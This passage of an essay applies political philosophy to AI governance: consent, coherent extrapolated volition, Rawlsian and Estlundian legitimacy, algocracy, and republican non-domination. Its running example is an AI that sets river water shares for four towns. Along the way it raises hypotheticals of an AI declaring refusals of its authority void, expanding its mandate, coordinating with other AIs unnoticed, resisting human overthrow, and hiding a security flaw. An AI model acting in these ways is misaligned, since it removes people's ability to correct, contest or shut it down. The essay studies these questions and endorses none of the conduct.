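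He thinks the citizens would still have lost something, because they would no longer authorise their laws. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, his employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would later have asked him to order the same furniture.

Slater thinks the referendum doesn't solve this. Autonomy is a feature of a whole life (or a society's life), so people must authorise decisions regularly. They must also be informed, because they can't be responsible for a decision's consequences if they know nothing about what was decided or why. If Landru is a black box, meaning nobody can tell how it reaches its conclusions, the public can't authorise its laws. Slater proposes combining public votes with an AI that explains its reasons. Not everyone has to understand the explanations, as long as some people do and can pass them on.

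This argument shows less about consent than it might seem to. Slater grants that an employer who has told her assistant to make such decisions isn't wronged when he does, though she may feel that something is missing. People can likewise consent to a decision-maker without authorising each decision in Slater's sense, but they can't then claim the decisions as their own. Their consent also covers only the kind of decision they had in mind, so an employer who lets her assistant choose the furniture hasn't agreed to let him sell the building.

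Explanations may not help much if the gap in ability is very large. An explanation simple enough for any human to follow might leave out the reasons that decided the matter, and people would struggle to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one.

### What people would or should agree to

Because actual consent is hard to obtain, many philosophers settle for hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were, say, reasonable and well informed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Simmons complains that such theories rely on the moral force of choice but give little weight to what anyone actually chooses. Telling someone that his own values commit him to an institution may give him a good reason to accept it, but a promise binds him more directly, through something he did.

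In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch gave hypothetical consent a limited role. He distinguished two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't replace sovereignty, but it may matter to non-alienation. An unconscious patient can't exercise sovereignty, but her doctors still have reason to ask what she would have wanted, so that the treatment fits her values. If the upstream people care deeply about sharing water fairly, an AI that shares it fairly won't alienate them from their values, but it will have taken away their final say.

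Estlund's substitute, which he calls normative consent, depends on what people ought to choose rather than what they would choose. In an example from his book *Democratic Authority*, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger would be wrong to refuse to put himself under her direction. Estlund concludes that a refusal would be void, and that she has authority over him just as if he had agreed.

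A refusal is usually still binding even when refusing is wrong. Someone who promises his brother a kidney and backs out on the morning of the operation may be acting very badly, but the surgeon still can't take it. Estlund can reply that his principle is about who can give us duties, not what others may do to us by force. That would leave the AI without a justification for closing the sluice.

The river also differs from the crash, where there was one flight attendant and no time. The upstream town would be wrong to reject every common rule, but it isn't obviously wrong to prefer a more error-prone panel that includes its own delegates. Someone also has to decide which refusals are wrongful. If the AI is better than any human at moral reasoning, it looks like the natural judge, and it could then declare every refusal of its own authority void.

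### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should start from what humanity would want under better conditions. He didn't call this consent, but it amounts to hypothetical consent by humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He calls Fred's choice of A his decision, and says that Fred's volition is for B. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would also leave out desires that they wouldn't want it to count. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition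 doesn't include the murder.

Some of these predictions would be harder to explain to the person than others, a difference Yudkowsky calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained the prediction to him. At medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

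Coherence means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are predictable, consistent and not strongly opposed. Unlike majority rule, this standard might let a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity block a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky wanted steering humanity into one specific future to require more agreement than ruling out a bad one. While writing the paper, he began to doubt that these weightings belonged in the starting design, which he meant only as a first step that could rewrite or replace itself. If people's wishes didn't cohere at all, the system should fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer.

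The scheme was supposed to keep programmers from imposing their own values. Yudkowsky thought they had no special right to choose for everyone, and that any fixed list of principles would make the mistakes of whoever wrote it permanent. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would never agree to adopt his values, but they might agree to extrapolate everyone's, so he took the same advice himself. Under the scheme, programmers could switch the system off before it began to act irrevocably, but they must not steer it. Yudkowsky also had personal reasons, and wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post, that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

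The scheme reduces the programmers' influence but doesn't remove it. Yudkowsky conceded that they still choose how to extrapolate, and that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. He also saw that an extrapolated majority might vote to exclude a minority. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would have to write it. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it, but ordinary people would have no veto.

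Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, applied the same concern to whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful AI. He expects that a few people will have to stop someone from destroying the world with AI, without the world's agreement. He argues that they must not then decide the future themselves, but should leave that to "some healthy process" that allows for moral growth, perhaps including what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the long reflection. Like Adelstein, he thinks no society should lock in its current morals. He mentions Yudkowsky's proposal but chooses not to discuss it, because in his experience a fair number of people hear such plans as just another political opinion.

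Consent theorists could accept part of this, since protecting people from an attack doesn't require authority over them. But stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI for years would be very close to governing them. One commenter on the essay thought planning for such an act was itself dangerous, and noted that states can negotiate arms control treaties in less than five years. The people who act would also choose the process and judge whether it was healthy, so they could hardly avoid having some influence on the result.

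### Can a wiser self bind the present one?

Suppose the upstream town has 1,000 adults, and 900 of them reject the AI's shares. The AI correctly predicts that 400 of the 900 would accept if someone explained the flow data to them, another 300 would accept only after years of study that changed what they care about, and 200 never would. Counting the 100 who already accept, 800 adults would hypothetically agree, even though 900 actually refuse.

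The AI doesn't need to rely on its prediction that the 400 would consent, because it can show them the data and ask. If the prediction is right, they will actually consent. The prediction matters on its own only when there is no time to ask, such as on the night of a flood.

The 300 are the real test, because they would have to change before they agreed. Yudkowsky's own rule for human helpers is that they shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thought that AIs called for different precautions, partly because the human rule guards against our poor predictions and habit of meddling. He also didn't think a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would help him.

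Better predictions weaken one reason for the rule, but they don't explain how a wish that someone doesn't have could give anyone a right over him. The prediction may also depend on how he is assumed to become wiser. The same farmer might want one thing after ten years of studying hydrology and another after ten years of living downstream, so whoever chooses between these paths strongly influences the answer.

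Yudkowsky claimed too little for his proposal to support a theory of legitimacy. He wrote that it would have "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match its conclusions. In Simmons's terms, the proposal might help justify what a powerful AI does, but it couldn't give the AI legitimate authority over the 300, let alone over the 200 who would never agree.

An AI could legitimately act on predictions of what people would want if they had actually consented to this. A resident might tell the AI to follow what she would want if she understood the river, until she tells it to stop. An employer does much the same when she asks her assistant to order whatever she would choose if she had time to read the catalogue. The AI then uses the prediction to decide how to exercise authority that the resident has given it. Its decisions bind only the people who have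 given such an instruction, and it must stop when they say so, even if it predicts that they will regret it.

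## The view that power must be justifiable to those under it

Some philosophers look for a standard of legitimacy between good results and actual consent. They hold that power over an upstream farmer who never agreed to the AI's rule may still be legitimate if the province can justify it to him in terms he has no good reason to reject.

The best-known version of this view is John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which holds that political power is legitimate only when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) connects this principle with two features of politics. First, people enter a political society by birth and leave it by death, and Rawls did not think that a right to emigrate makes accepting its authority voluntary. Second, political power is always coercive, but in a constitutional regime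 it belongs to all citizens equally, so anyone who uses it to impose a view on other citizens is using power that is equally theirs.

Rawls applied this to the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the Church, which Pope Boniface VIII proclaimed in 1302. He thought it unreasonable to enforce the doctrine because reasonable people are bound to disagree about it, and he could say so without calling it false. In his view, people can consistently believe both that their own moral outlook is true and that imposing it would be unreasonable. An AI could therefore be right about every question of value and still fail Rawls's test by imposing its answers.

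The test applies to the constitution, not to each ruling under it, so the upstream town may hate its share and still have reason to endorse the arrangement that produced it. But the justification has to address the town's people. Rawls distinguishes explaining legitimacy from explaining how the powerful can satisfy themselves that they are acting properly. The province can satisfy itself with ten years of engineers' reviews, but it has not answered the towns' objections. It is less clear whose objections count. Song points out in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy* that Rawls did little to develop the principle, and David Estlund has gone further on this question.

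### Experts and bosses

Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable concedes almost everything its defenders want. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others. If sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and Estlund needs no deeper theory of truth than that.
2. Some people know better than others what should be done. Nearly everyone thinks that some people's political judgment is much worse than other people's.
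3. It doesn't follow that those who know better may rule. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"
4. To gain a right to rule, the knowers would need a justification that others can accept, and others may reasonably doubt that these are the people who know.

Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, a justification of political power must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. It need not be acceptable to everyone, since that would give Nazis a veto. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so it doesn't count against an arrangement that someone objects to not being made king or thinks it gives too much power to the fairies. A qualified view can still be mistaken. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. By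 this standard, an upstream resident who thinks the AI takes orders from river spirits has no qualified objection, but one who thinks it gives too little weight to long use probably does, whether or not she is right.

Estlund offers no general test for telling the two kinds of objection apart. He also assumes the claim about the pope without arguing for it.

### Why people can reject any set of experts

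Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), argues against what he considers the strongest proposal, John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes. He grants that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely. But giving educated citizens more votes wouldn't necessarily make a country better governed, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways. If they are mostly rich, white or male, their biases might outweigh the benefits of their schooling.

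Mill could reply by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people with the right proportions of each class, race and sex. Someone might still suspect a bias that nobody can measure, such as an unusual number of racists in the sample, or just suspect that the sample is distorted in some way nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines that the educated turn out to be more sexually frustrated than other people and to govern with an irrational puritanism. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, he thinks suspicions like these are neither crazy nor malicious. They therefore defeat the proposal even if they are false. He doubts that any other form of epistocracy would do better than Mill's.

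Much of this applies to an AI too. People can reasonably suspect that its training or makers have left it with a flaw that no one has tested for, even though it isn't a sample of citizens.

Estlund still thinks a procedure's accuracy matters. If fairness were enough, he argues, we could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because no one can influence the outcome. A jury's verdict binds jailers and would-be vigilantes even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty. Democratic decisions bind people for a similar reason. They come from the most accurate procedure that all qualified views can accept, even if a more accurate one exists. He adds that people would be wrong to refuse such a procedure, which is enough to bind them under his theory of normative consent.

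In the river example, the towns do better than a coin flip but much worse than the AI. Estlund would leave the decisions to the towns if there are qualified objections to the AI deciding and none to the towns deciding. But a farmer downstream could object to the towns' extra mistakes. Brennan makes a similar point in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He accepts that epistocracy seems to fail the qualified acceptability requirement, but argues that it is still less unjust than universal suffrage, which subjects people to incompetent rule. If every arrangement faces some qualified objection, we have to ask which objection is worse. The best reply on Estlund's behalf is that giving every town a say doesn't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser.

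Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* rejects expert rule without relying on the premise that power must be acceptable to those under it. It argues that expert authority can at best make up for people's own unreliability, and only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't run into much the same problems. For instance, townspeople too biased to divide their water fairly may also be too biased to judge when an AI should be obeyed.

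Aristotle usually preferred a large group to a wise few, because even the wisest decide better with others' help. But as Estlund reports, he accepted that someone so wise that others had nothing to add ought to rule. A superintelligence might fit that description, but a wider gap in wisdom doesn't make its superiority any easier for other people to recognise. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that legitimate rule depends on authorisation that people can make conditional, and asks "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" If nobody is, people would be deferring blindly.

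### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes a similar argument about software. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part. He has in mind ordinary programs, such as one that picks out likely tax evaders, rather than machines seizing power. His concern is opacity, meaning that people can't understand the basis for a decision. He sets aside hiddenness, his term for the covert collection of people's data.

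Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for either. He describes an Amazon warehouse in which software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without its help. He thinks this level of understanding isn't enough when a system coerces people. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors that lead to an audit, though they don't need every technical detail.

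This is stricter than Mill's standard, which was that people should be able to understand why someone has more influence than they do. The upstream town could easily understand why the province trusts the AI, since its forecasts are better. Danaher would also want the town to understand something of how the AI arrived at the town's share. He bases this requirement on the moral equality of citizens. It is a demanding standard that existing governments often fail to meet. Danaher accepts this, and calls our present reliance on experts a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can.

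One response is to resist these systems by blocking or dismantling them. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov urged people to sabotage them. Danaher doubts that resistance would work, because the systems are everywhere and hard to notice. Resistance would also sacrifice benefits. Algorithms can find tax fraud that understaffed agencies miss, and with careful design they might be less biased than officials.

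The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems while preserving people's ability to take part. Danaher considers four versions:

- Governments could insist on human review, as EU law already did for some automated decisions. Review achieves little if nobody can interpret the system, and if only specialists can, citizens end up depending on the specialists.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's reasoning. This might narrow the gap between citizens and specialists, but probably not the gap between humans and systems that process billions of data points.
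- Citizens could turn cameras and other recording devices on the authorities. They would collect more data, but the data wouldn't explain the algorithms.
- Each person could have an algorithm of their own to interpret the others. They would then depend on whoever built it, and Danaher notes that human-computer chess teams did better when the human deferred to the machine. Merging human minds with computers might avoid this, but it is highly speculative.

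He thought combining compulsory review with enhancement was the most promising approach, but doubted that the technology would arrive in time. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives further reason to doubt that explanations are enough, because publishing how an algorithm works, or telling people what would have changed its decision, can leave them dependent on AI experts and officials.

### Does an algorithm owe anyone an explanation?

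Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties and of the public's rights. A minister who conceals her reasons, for example, may breach a duty to account for her decisions. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human governments apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

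This objection would be strongest against an AI that acted for no person or government. The river AI acts for the province, which owes the towns reasons for cutting their water. The province still owes those reasons if it hands the decision to something that has no duties, just as an employer still owes wages if a computer runs the payroll. Rawls's principle also applies whether or not the ruler has duties, because it is a condition on power. An arrangement fails that condition if reasonable residents couldn't endorse it, whoever or whatever makes the decisions.

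### What a record of success can settle

Estlund's suspicions about the educated concern a credential, which is only indirect evidence of good judgment. A record of results is better evidence, because a hidden flaw that made decisions worse would tend to show up in it. After ten years of forecasts that the towns can check, a resident has a very weak case for insisting that some unknown bias is ruining the forecasts. He might still worry about a kind of drought that the basin has never seen, but that worry applies to any forecaster. A public record could probably put the AI's skill at forecasting beyond qualified objection.

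Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), contrasts politics with car repair. We can tell which mechanic is better because we agree that a car should run smoothly. But we disagree about the goals of politics, so we have no agreed way to judge the most important decisions.

Suppose that in a dry year the panel's shares would leave 60 fields dry and 40 households on rations. If the AI's shares would leave 40 fields dry and 20 households on rations, they are better however people weigh fields against households. If the AI's shares would instead leave 30 fields dry and 50 households on rations, they would save 30 fields but put 10 more households on rations. That is an improvement only if one rationed household matters less than three dry fields.

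So a record can overcome disagreement about values only if the AI does better by every standard a reasonable person might hold. Preventing some disasters would come close to this. Christopher Jay, discussing Estlund's book, lists what the book calls "primary bads": war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide. It would be hard to question the competence of an AI that prevented famines and made nothing else worse. The river case is different because the upstream town loses a fifth of its water.

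Skill at forecasting isn't good evidence of moral wisdom either. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats epistemic authority, roughly a superior position to know, as relative to a subject and a goal. An authority on rainfall may have no special insight into fairness. If the AI somehow did prove to every qualified point of view that its judgment about values was superior, Estlund's main objection would no longer apply, and anyone who still denied its right to rule would need a different argument.

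### Rost's six conditions

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks how much government depends on people being able to judge their rulers. He sets out six conditions for giving an AI a governing role and applies them first to existing institutions, then to a superintelligence with a limited mandate.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
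| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to authority | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to answer, and sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
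| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' challenges to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the system. He thinks several AIs that check one another might solve the resilience problem, since a single system is a single point of failure. Independent reviewers could enforce limits on the AI's mandate, but they would be under constant pressure. Legislatures might keep voting to give a successful system more to do, crises would create opportunities for it to exceed its powers, and the boundaries between problems are often unclear. In the river example, a mandate over water shares could easily expand to cover reservoirs, then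 crops, then housing.

Rost also argues that safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together. Even when a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Understanding a superintelligence's reasons, assessing its answers and contesting its decisions would all require the same ability to evaluate it, which people might lack.

Rost's claim about legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A sentencing program whose maker keeps its workings secret is opaque, but better tools or disclosure could fix that. Humans might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost concedes that if the problem is only opacity, the failure is no longer structural.

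Rost may overestimate how often incomprehensible reasoning would prevent justification, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. People can check that a school timetable never gives a teacher two classes at once without knowing how a computer built it. If the AI can show that its shares meet conditions the towns have agreed on, the towns may have a justification they can accept without following its reasoning. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. The difficulty remains where people dispute the conditions, or where only the AI can tell whether the conditions still capture what people care about.

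Rost's argument may also be circular, because he takes his conditions from democratic and republican theories that were likely to reject such a ruler. He replies that the conditions give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that they can distinguish between human institutions, but an instrumentalist such as Arneson could still deny that every good ruler has to meet them.

### Norms built into AI systems

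AI systems can also impose norms on people without holding any office. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant gives its user no orders, so it doesn't claim authority over her. But it may restrict what she can do, and if this is coercion, the people who chose its norms are the ones coercing her.

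Whether it is coercion depends on the alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, she is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket. If everybody has to shop through the same assistant, she may well be coerced. Rawls draws a similar distinction between politics and voluntary associations. One assistant among many is like a club that people can leave, while a compulsory one is more like a state.

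Some writers conclude that the people an AI affects should choose its norms democratically instead of leaving the choice to experts. Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who defends this view on grounds of coercion must show four things: that built-in norms can coerce users, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid unjustified coercion in some other way. None of these is easy to show. A democratic procedure relies on norms of its own, such as the equality of votes, which some people may reasonably reject. Estlund's requirement that power be acceptable to all qualified views has the same problem, since people disagree about it too. And the norms that everyone could agree on might be too few to regulate an AI. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against monopoly.

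*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that current proposals for democratic alignment aren't really democratic. These proposals include crowdsourcing moral judgments, training models on human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for building norms into a model, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms. They are right about the techniques, but their reply doesn't justify a developer writing the principles or picking the raters without consulting anyone else.

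Their main suggestion for preventing coercion is to keep several AIs with different norms available. This could work well for shopping assistants, but it wouldn't help the four towns, which must all follow the same set of shares.

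## The view that rule by a benevolent superior is still unfreedom

Even if the province found a justification for the AI's rule that every reasonable resident could accept, and the AI kept setting fair shares for a century, republicans would still call the four towns unfree. Republicanism here means a tradition of thought that began in ancient Rome and defines freedom by contrast with slavery. Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary defender, said in an interview with Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant having no "boss". A slave whose gentle owner lets him do as he likes still has a boss, so by this definition he is not free.

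### Power that nobody checks

Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* gave three conditions for domination, which Luck quotes in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). The dominating party must be able to interfere, it must be able to do so arbitrarily, and the interference must affect choices that would otherwise be the other party's to make. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains what these conditions involve:

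- Interfering with a choice means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The AI interferes when it closes a sluice, and it would also interfere if it published false flow figures.
- An arbitrary power is one that nobody checks. The word describes who controls the power and doesn't imply that anyone uses it badly, so an AI could hold arbitrary power even if all its rulings were wise.
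- The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, meaning those that are important for living well in a particular society and that everyone can exercise at once. Pettit includes access to material resources, and a farming town's use of its river would surely count.

Only an agent can dominate, so a drought that took a fifth of the upstream town's water wouldn't dominate the town. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. The river AI easily meets this definition. If it were only a tool, the province would be the agent using it, and the towns would still be dominated.

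A kind master meets all three conditions. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics lets her speak freely at election time. She can do so only because he permits it. This is domination even if he is very unlikely to change his mind, and even if she doesn't know that he could fire her. Whether people would feel such a loss is therefore a separate question. Pettit's test is whether people are secure enough to look one another in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power.

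An AI might be easier to live under than a human master in one respect. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit treats a need to ingratiate oneself with the powerful as a sign of unfreedom. The towns would gain nothing by flattering an AI that looked only at flow data and crop needs, and they could safely insult it, though they would still have reason to fear what it could do.

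### Freedom as non-interference

On the rival view, people are free to make a choice if nobody has restricted it or is likely to, so a benevolent ruler who never interferes, and almost certainly never will, does not reduce their freedom. Pettit rejects this view because it seems to imply that a slave with a kindly owner is free. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, calls this the case of the "lucky slave".

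Under both views, the upstream town may have lost freedom, because the AI has cut its share of the water and will close its sluice if it takes more. The views differ most clearly about the lower towns, which have more water than before. A defender of non-interference could say that these towns have lost no freedom, but Pettit would say that the AI dominates them too.

Suppose the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly cutting off water to one of these towns. A town on another river has the same chance of losing its water to a landslide. Pettit thinks the first town has an extra complaint because an agent has power over it, and that this complaint would remain even if the chance fell to 1 in a million. People who think only the probability of interference matters would see no extra loss of freedom in the first town.

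The lucky slave example gives Pettit some support, but less than it first appears to. Slavery is wrong for many reasons, including the insult of being someone's property, so our certainty that the slave is badly off doesn't show that unchecked power is the reason. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined".

### How a state could avoid being a master

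Pettit doesn't object to all interference. In an example from Simpson, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. The friend restricts the man's choice on terms that the man set.

Citizens can't each set terms for the state, because they disagree, but Pettit thinks they can control it together. They need to limit three powers:

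- A constitutional right to leave stops the state from keeping people inside its borders.
- General and stable laws, with independent courts, stop it from singling people out.
- Elections limit its discretion over which laws to make, and so does the ability of any person or group to contest its decisions in court, in the press or on the streets.

If people share equally enough in this control, those who lose out from a decision have reason to think they just had tough luck. Pettit's example is a decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. She may hate the decision, but the system would have produced it even if no official had anything against her.

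Pettit's test applies to a system that people control, and nobody on the river controls the AI. So the arrangement can't pass the test, even if the upstream town also thinks its smaller share is tough luck because the AI isn't hostile to it.

Simpson argues that no state could meet this standard, because a people strong enough to restrain its government would also be strong enough to turn on any one citizen. He imagines three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave. No master can interfere alone, but the slave can still do as he wants only with their joint permission. Pettit replies that an agent that could interfere now is different from separate people who might one day join together and become able to. Drivers collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists together.

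If Simpson is right, the towns were never free, and the AI only replaced one master with another. The dispute also matters for the suggestion that several AIs could check one another. Pettit thinks that separate agents dominate someone together only if each knows that the others would support it. AIs that could exchange messages in milliseconds might learn this about one another very quickly, perhaps without anyone noticing.

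### Sparrow's argument against friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to AI in 2023. He was responding to the hope that developers could make a superintelligence friendly to us. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, had said that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets, and Sparrow argued that this would be a bad outcome even if they were kind. His argument, which Luck sets out in premises, runs roughly as follows:

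1. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere in our choices, and we would have no reliable control over how it used this power.
2. Anything that has such power over us dominates us, even if it never uses it.
3. We are unfree if something dominates us, however well it treats us.
4. We should want to be free.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that we would not be free just because a superintelligence asked what we wanted, listened to our discussions and acted on the result. For citizens to be free, their government must be "hostage to reason", so that they can stop it if it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that humans could overthrow a superintelligence, which would mean that it carried out our wishes only for as long as it wanted to.

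#### An AI that cannot want to harm us

Sparrow accepts that we could remain free if the AI were unable to act against our interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, and he questions whether something with such restricted desires would be an agent at all. The second doubt is weak. As Luck points out, you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent.

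Pettit's theory may leave some room for such an AI. He thinks a moral commitment not to interfere isn't enough, because people can abandon their commitments out of weakness or malice. But Simpson reports that Pettit would accept a check that puts interference "cognitively off the menu", or an internal check that disables someone as a phobia does. If an AI couldn't consider cutting off a town's water, it might not dominate the town in that respect.

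The restriction would have to cover particular acts, since an AI that couldn't want to harm the upstream town might still take half its water, believing that this did no harm. The AI's makers would also have to be unable to lift the restriction. If they could do so with a software update, the town would depend on their goodwill instead. A steel stop that kept the sluice from closing completely would be more reliable, because it would work whatever the AI wanted, and the townspeople could see whether anyone had removed it.

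### Would such a master be so bad?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. The philosopher Richard Swinburne defines God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and argues that such a being must also be perfectly good. This God could interfere in our choices even if he never did, and we couldn't control or remove him. Sparrow's reasoning therefore implies that we should hope God doesn't exist. Anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

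Luck rejects the fourth premise, that we should want to be free. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us less free, but he thinks we should want only "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something can still interfere when it should. He imagines that technology has made humanity so decadent that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that could threaten its luxury. He argues that it would be better to have an AI that can act against our interests and steps in than one that can't and fails to prevent the attacks, even though the first AI dominates us. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing this power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

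Luck's examples show that freedom isn't all that matters, and a republican can agree. We can want to be free and still think that freedom sometimes requires too great a sacrifice. They count against the inference from wanting freedom to not wanting any friendly superintelligence, but the fourth premise can still be true as a claim about one good among others. A republican could even support the AI in the alien case on republican grounds, because humanity was about to dominate or destroy everyone else.

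The comparison with God is less helpful for deciding whether to build or appoint a ruler. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but we would have to judge from evidence whether an AI is good, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Nobody appoints God either, so someone could be glad that a good God exists and still object to a provincial government giving four towns a master. Parental power is also different because it normally ends when children grow up, and Luck acknowledges that domination may be permissible for children but not for adults.

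If Luck is right, the towns may have good reason to put up with the AI. But that wouldn't give the AI a right to their obedience, and the same is true of Adelstein's case for handoff.

### Is it a matter of inferiority?

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) defends a related but different complaint, against being set beneath others in a social hierarchy. He argues that many familiar political ideas make sense only if people can object to this. In Pettit's summary, one person can be inferior to another because the other has power over her, has more power over other people than she does, or enjoys more regard for no good reason. These inequalities are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

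Pettit argues that goodwill could solve the problem of inferiority, which concerns Kolodny, but not the problem of domination, which concerns Pettit himself. If the law gave a husband power over his wife but he regretted having it and never used it, she might not be his inferior, but he would still dominate her.

Kolodny restricts his complaint to human beings. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to critics, Kolodny (2025) writes that "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority". In his view, a state can't be anyone's superior, but the officials who make its decisions can. By the same reasoning, a complaint about the river AI would really be about whoever controls it. If a provincial minister could adjust how the AI weighs orchards against households, the upstream farmers would have a complaint about being inferior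 to the minister.

If nobody could influence the AI, the farmers might have no such complaint. Kolodny's condition of equal influence requires that each person have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how those in power use that power. This condition is met when nobody has any influence, so an AI beyond all human control could meet it better than the old panel, whose members had more say than ordinary farmers. The farmers could still complain about losing water, because Kolodny also recognises claims that don't depend on hierarchy. But it would be odd if people could end their inferiority by making themselves all equally powerless.

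The restriction to human beings is also less obviously right for AIs than for organisations. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. This seems true of a ministry, but less clearly true of an AI that talks to a farmer every day, remembers what she says and turns down her requests. Kolodny suggests that our dislike of inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, so the farmer may well resent the AI as she would a condescending official. If AIs became members of society with political rights, as Adelstein proposes, there would be much less reason to exclude them. Pettit's complaint applies to any agent, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are excluded.

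### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Writers on AI sometimes distinguish two kinds of handoff. People hand over decisions when they let an AI make them, even if a human still formally approves each one. They hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not to. A programmer who accepts all of an AI's design choices has handed over decisions. If the AI could hide a security flaw in her software without her noticing, she has also handed over trust.

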